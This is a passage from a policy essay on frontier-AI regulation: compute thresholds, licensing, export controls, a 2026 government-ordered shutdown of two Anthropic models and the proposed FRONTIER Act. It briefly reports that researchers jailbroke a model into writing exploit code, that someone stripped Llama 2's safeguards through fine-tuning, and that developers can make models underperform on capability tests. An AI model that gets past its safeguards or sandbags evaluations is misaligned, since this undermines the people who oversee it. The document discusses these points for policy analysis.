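Scharre's remaining premise, that the rule would affect few developers, was a safe assumption in 2024, when no known model had reached 10^26 FLOP. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models will exceed such thresholds. They projected the total compute available for AI, estimated the share going to training, and divided that share among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. By the end of 2028, they expect 103 to 306 models above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, with a median of 165, and 45 to 148 above 10^26, with a median of 81. These ranges are 90 percent intervals for cumulative totals, and they expect each year to add more models than the last.

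In a separate forecast from May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2030 projection ranges from 61 models in its conservative scenario to 528 in its aggressive one.

Neither forecast has had a demanding test. Kumar and Manning report that their intervals contain all the observed counts for 2020 to 2023, but they fitted the model to those same years. Both forecasts also rely on a database of notable models, which misses more of the smaller models as the frontier advances. Epoch AI counts a base model and its later variants as one model, so a law that treated each variant as a new model would cover more models than Epoch AI counts.

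More models may not mean many more developers, since one company may release several models a year, so Scharre's premise could hold for a while even if the forecasts are right. But a regulator that has to read a safety report for each model would have far more work with 81 models than with two, the number known to be above 10^26 in April 2025. Kumar and Manning suggest either hiring more staff and setting lighter requirements for low-risk models, or removing some models from the rule.

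### Other triggers

A threshold could also move automatically. Kumar and Manning consider a rule that covers any new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest one so far. Their median forecast is 14 to 16 such models a year through 2028, which would give a regulator a fairly steady workload. But one company's very large run would exempt other companies' models without making them any safer. Developers would also need to know the size of the largest run, which its owner may keep secret. The rule makes sense if the concern is unknown capabilities, but it does nothing about a known dangerous capability that becomes cheap to train.

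Capability tests come closer to measuring the danger itself. However, a developer can run them only once a model exists, which is too late for duties that should apply before training, such as protecting the training process from theft. Heim and Koessler add that testers can miss a capability and that companies can make a model underperform on purpose. Ball and Ramakrishnan identify a worse incentive. If finding a dangerous capability brings a company under regulation, the company has a reason not to look for one. This is a good argument against using tests to decide which companies a law covers, but a much weaker argument against requiring tests from companies it already covers.

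Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers instead of individual models. Their sample law covers anyone who spends, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion a year on research and development for advanced general-purpose AI. Under this approach, regulators would not have to decide when an updated model counts as new, and the rules would also cover risks that no model threshold addresses, such as the theft of a secret training method. A company might divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold, but they note that courts and regulators already deal with this tactic in banking and labor law.

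If dangerous capabilities become cheap, as Scharre's cost curves would predict, small companies will have them too, and a $1 billion trigger will miss those companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this weakness and write that they have no very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) raise a similar concern. They consider generic thresholds based on the developer undesirable because small organizations can build influential and potentially risky models. Their main example of such a threshold is the number of employees, a poorer guide than spending on AI. They advise lawmakers to choose a measure that fits the purpose of each rule and to be able to change both the measure and the threshold value.

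### One model under each rule

A developer might finish a model in 2026 after using 5 × 10^25 FLOP for initial training and another 2 × 10^25 for reasoning training, then give it good tools and plenty of computing power for each answer. Heim and Koessler cite estimates, made before reasoning models appeared, that improvements after initial training can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute. By those estimates, the model would perform like one with 2.5 × 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP of initial training. The largest known runs of 2026 are estimated at about 10^27 FLOP.

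| Rule | Does it cover the model? |
|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 10^26 | No, the total is 7 × 10^25 |
| EU threshold of 10^25 | Yes |
| Threshold lowered since 2024 to track capability (1.4 × 10^25) | Yes |
| Threshold raised to the largest runs (about 10^27) | No |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run (10^26) | No |
| Capability test | Yes, if the test finds the capability, but only after training |
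| Developer spending over $1 billion a year | Depends on the developer |

At Scharre's rates, the two stages of training would cost about $56 million, which a large laboratory or a well-funded startup could afford. Ball and Ramakrishnan also discuss a mixed rule, under which a developer that has trained any model above 10^26 FLOP has duties covering all its risky activities. This rule would cover the model if a large laboratory had built it. If the developer were a startup with no model above 10^26 FLOP, only the two lower thresholds and the capability test would apply.

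## Licensing, controls on trained models and the US policy debate

A threshold determines which models a rule covers, but not what the rule requires. Under a notification rule such as Biden's 2023 order, a developer tells the government about a training run and can then proceed. A license to train requires approval before the run starts, when there is no model to test. A license to release doesn't restrict training but lets the government block the public release of a finished model. An export control restricts which foreigners may receive a model, though Americans can in principle keep using it.

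Scharre suggests export controls on some trained models because a Chinese laboratory can get around chip controls by downloading an American company's open weights instead of training its own frontier model. Removing a model's safeguards also takes little compute. Someone made an "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama 2 with 19 hours of training and posted it online for anyone to use.

Export control is an awkward way to close this gap. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that US export rules exempt software that has already spread widely, and that a company can claim this exemption if it posts its weights publicly. To keep the weights from Chinese laboratories, the government would have to stop the company from posting them at all, which amounts to requiring a license for release.

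### Scharre's licensing scheme

Scharre went much further in *Regulating AI Is Easier Than You Think* (2024), his essay for TIME. He proposed letting only authorized data centers acquire large numbers of advanced chips, and only licensed companies use them to train the most capable models. Japan, the Netherlands and the United States, which supply essential chipmaking technology, would help lead an arrangement restricting chips to countries with similar rules. Those countries would have to track the chips, know who was using them and ensure that training and deployment were safe. Scharre does not say who would grant licenses or what applicants would have to show.

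He also wants governments to provide shared computing. Trusted researchers and companies could use powerful models through a national cloud without anyone having to release the weights. Countries could also build a joint facility like CERN, the physics laboratory with 23 member nations.

The scheme follows the example of nuclear power. International institutions helped countries build reactors while restricting weapons-grade uranium and plutonium, and Scharre points out that 32 countries run nuclear power plants but only nine have nuclear weapons. Under the scheme, advanced chips would be restricted instead. They are hard to make, and a few countries control the supply. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits.

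Scharre's own report undermines the comparison, although the supply chain supports it. He assumes that the compute needed for a given AI capability halves every 8.4 months, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not. At that rate, better algorithms alone would let a developer match GPT-4 in 2027 with fewer than 180 of the same chips instead of about 25,000, running for the same length of time. A system that watches for large purchases would miss that. By leaving algorithmic progress out of the TIME essay, Scharre makes regulation look easier than his report implies.

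Licensing could still hold back the newest capabilities for a few years, since frontier developers need a huge number of chips. The delay might be very useful if, for example, software companies used it to fix the flaws that a new model can find.

### Objections to licensing

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, argued against licensing in a 2023 essay, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. Howard wrote that if AI becomes as powerful as supporters of licensing expect, keeping the strongest models inside a few approved organizations gives those organizations enormous power over everyone else. Scharre shares some of this worry and calls the industry's drift toward oligopoly bad for society and for business. The shared computing he proposes would help only partly, because researchers could use a powerful model on a national cloud, but the government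 would decide whom to trust with it.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has warned that controlling AI through computing power would require intrusive surveillance and deprive society of useful innovation. Scharre's scheme involves tracking chips and their users. This would affect few people as long as only training runs with tens of thousands of chips mattered. But as a dangerous capability becomes cheaper to train, a government has to monitor smaller and smaller buyers to keep it under control. The falling cost of training therefore strengthens Thierer's objection over time and weakens the nuclear comparison.

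Export law applies to foreign recipients, so a general license requirement for training models in the United States would need an act of Congress. A license requirement for publishing weights would probably also be challenged under the First Amendment on free speech grounds. Harvard Law Review traces the exemption for widely available software to the same protection of speech.

### Policy from January 2025 to June 2026

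In January 2025, in its final days, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which capped chip exports to many countries and created an export category for the weights of trained models. The category covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations but excluded models with published weights, so it would not have closed the gap that worried Scharre. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* quotes the administration's explanation that the rule "would have stifled American innovation".

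California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require disclosure rather than a license to train a model, and both use a threshold of 10^26 operations. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes them as part of an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. Biden's order had used the same threshold before Scharre's report came out, so the number is not evidence that he influenced these laws.

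On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order on AI innovation and security that established voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, as Mollenkamp reported for CQ Roll Call. Ten days later, the government used compulsory powers against two models already on the market.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

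Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it now needed a license to provide either model to any foreign person. The requirement applied to foreign nationals inside the United States and to the company's own foreign employees.

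Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it responded to the export control by switching off both models for everyone worldwide.

Anthropic complied but disputed the evidence. It wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described only one narrow jailbreak (a technique for getting around safeguards). Anthropic later tested other models on the same vulnerabilities. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find them all, and every model it tested could produce the one exploit.

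Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the government's letter contained no technical argument against it. Amazon may not have been the only source of concern. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that reviewers at the National Security Agency had also raised the possibility of jailbreaks. Anthropic had wanted to restrict what its models could be used for, and earlier in the year the Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk. Rasser notes that some people would call the June order retaliation, but he thinks the process was inadequate even if the government was right about the danger.

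On 26 June the government let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Before the government lifted the controls, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to major new models, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official testing.

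### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it needs a license for a particular kind of export. The department had often sent such letters about chip sales to specific Chinese buyers, but Just Security calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The dispute is about the word "release", because someone using Fable sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the source code. Harvard Law Review notes that Commerce explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and that it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The regulation cited in the letter also fit poorly,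 because it concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, while the order applied to every foreigner.

Loveless gives the case for the government in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. Export controls have always covered intangible technology. If officials believe that a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous cyber capabilities, the cautious choice is to stop access first and argue about the technical merits later. The Commerce Department could also point to the risk that foreign laboratories will use ordinary access to distill American models, a risk Anthropic itself has often complained about.

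Harvard Law Review's reply makes an analogy with ordinary software. The rules exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By that analogy, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a model's answers a release of technology.

The objection to the order looks stronger on the text of the existing rules, which were written mainly for things that people hand over. The government's underlying concern still makes sense, because an attacker who can use a model through a browser doesn't need its weights. Tech Policy Press describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology". Congress could write a law to cover that kind of access.

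Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, challenged the order in court on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the requirement a week later, writing in its letter that a license was no longer required for exports of the models, "including deemed export". It conceded nothing about whether it could require a license in the first place.

### The choice before Congress

Anthropic disputed the order but said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Rasser proposes a new agency to review the security of frontier models. He responds to the objection that industry would capture such an agency by saying that, in the June shutdown, one company's unvalidated claims about another's product already determined what the public could use.

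The main federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It would cover developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations, and would count reinforcement learning and other later training toward the total. Heavier duties would apply to developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, which would have to publish a safety framework and undergo annual audits. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also have to hire an independent verifier to continuously assess their safety measures.

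The bill would require verifiers, but not developers, to have a license. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only on a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

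This power probably would not have covered the June shutdown. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, and finding a few simple vulnerabilities would hardly qualify. Anthropic's point that other models could find the same vulnerabilities might have helped it less than expected, since the bill's exception for public information requires a source other than a foundation model. The bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model over imminent catastrophic risk, but Commerce could still try export controls on other grounds, such as the military-intelligence rule it cited in June.

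The way the bill updates its threshold is harder to defend. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires a new Under Secretary of Commerce to consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency", but lets the official only raise the 10^26 threshold. The official could not lower it even if models at the current threshold proved dangerous and could be matched with less computation. At Scharre's rate, a company could match a 2026 model at the threshold in 2028 with about a seventh of the operations. If it had never trained anything larger, it would have no duties under the bill.

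The bill would also stop states from imposing their own new transparency, audit and incident-reporting requirements on frontier developers to address catastrophic risk. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called an earlier draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode state law so broadly.

In October, Politico published Anthropic's draft bill, which the company had been sharing with congressional offices. It uses the same harm figures as the FRONTIER Act but would make it much harder to block a model. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), Commerce would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or to outside evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the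 model would harm its developer, its users and the public. Critics complained that the draft did not also require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Evaluators would need no license and could certify themselves.

After the events of June, Anthropic understandably wants a judge to decide. But a contested court case could take too long if a risk is imminent, and the FRONTIER Act's temporary orders, which are reviewed afterwards, handle that problem better. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, telling critics that the draft left out some of what the company would like to see in law. Cimino also promised to revise the draft's language on state laws.

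Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body on 14 July. It would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision. Companies would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. This would be voluntary at first but later a condition of selling the models in the United States, which would make it much like a license to release. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reports that the White House was reviewing a similar plan in July. Its authors compare the funding to that of credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They also doubt that current tests are good enough to certify a model that keeps changing.

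| Proposal | Who needs permission in advance? | Who can block a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Scharre's TIME scheme | Data centers buying many advanced chips, and companies training the most capable models | Whoever grants the licenses, which Scharre leaves open |
| FRONTIER Act | Verifiers only | The Secretary of Commerce, temporarily and subject to court review |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Nobody | A federal court, at the request of Commerce |
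| Hassabis's standards body | Developers releasing frontier models, once testing becomes compulsory | Probably the body or its government supervisor, but the details are unsettled |

Congress may choose none of these. In September, Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) that Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz were working on a separate bill with Senate Majority Leader John Thune. Gold's sources thought it was the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027.
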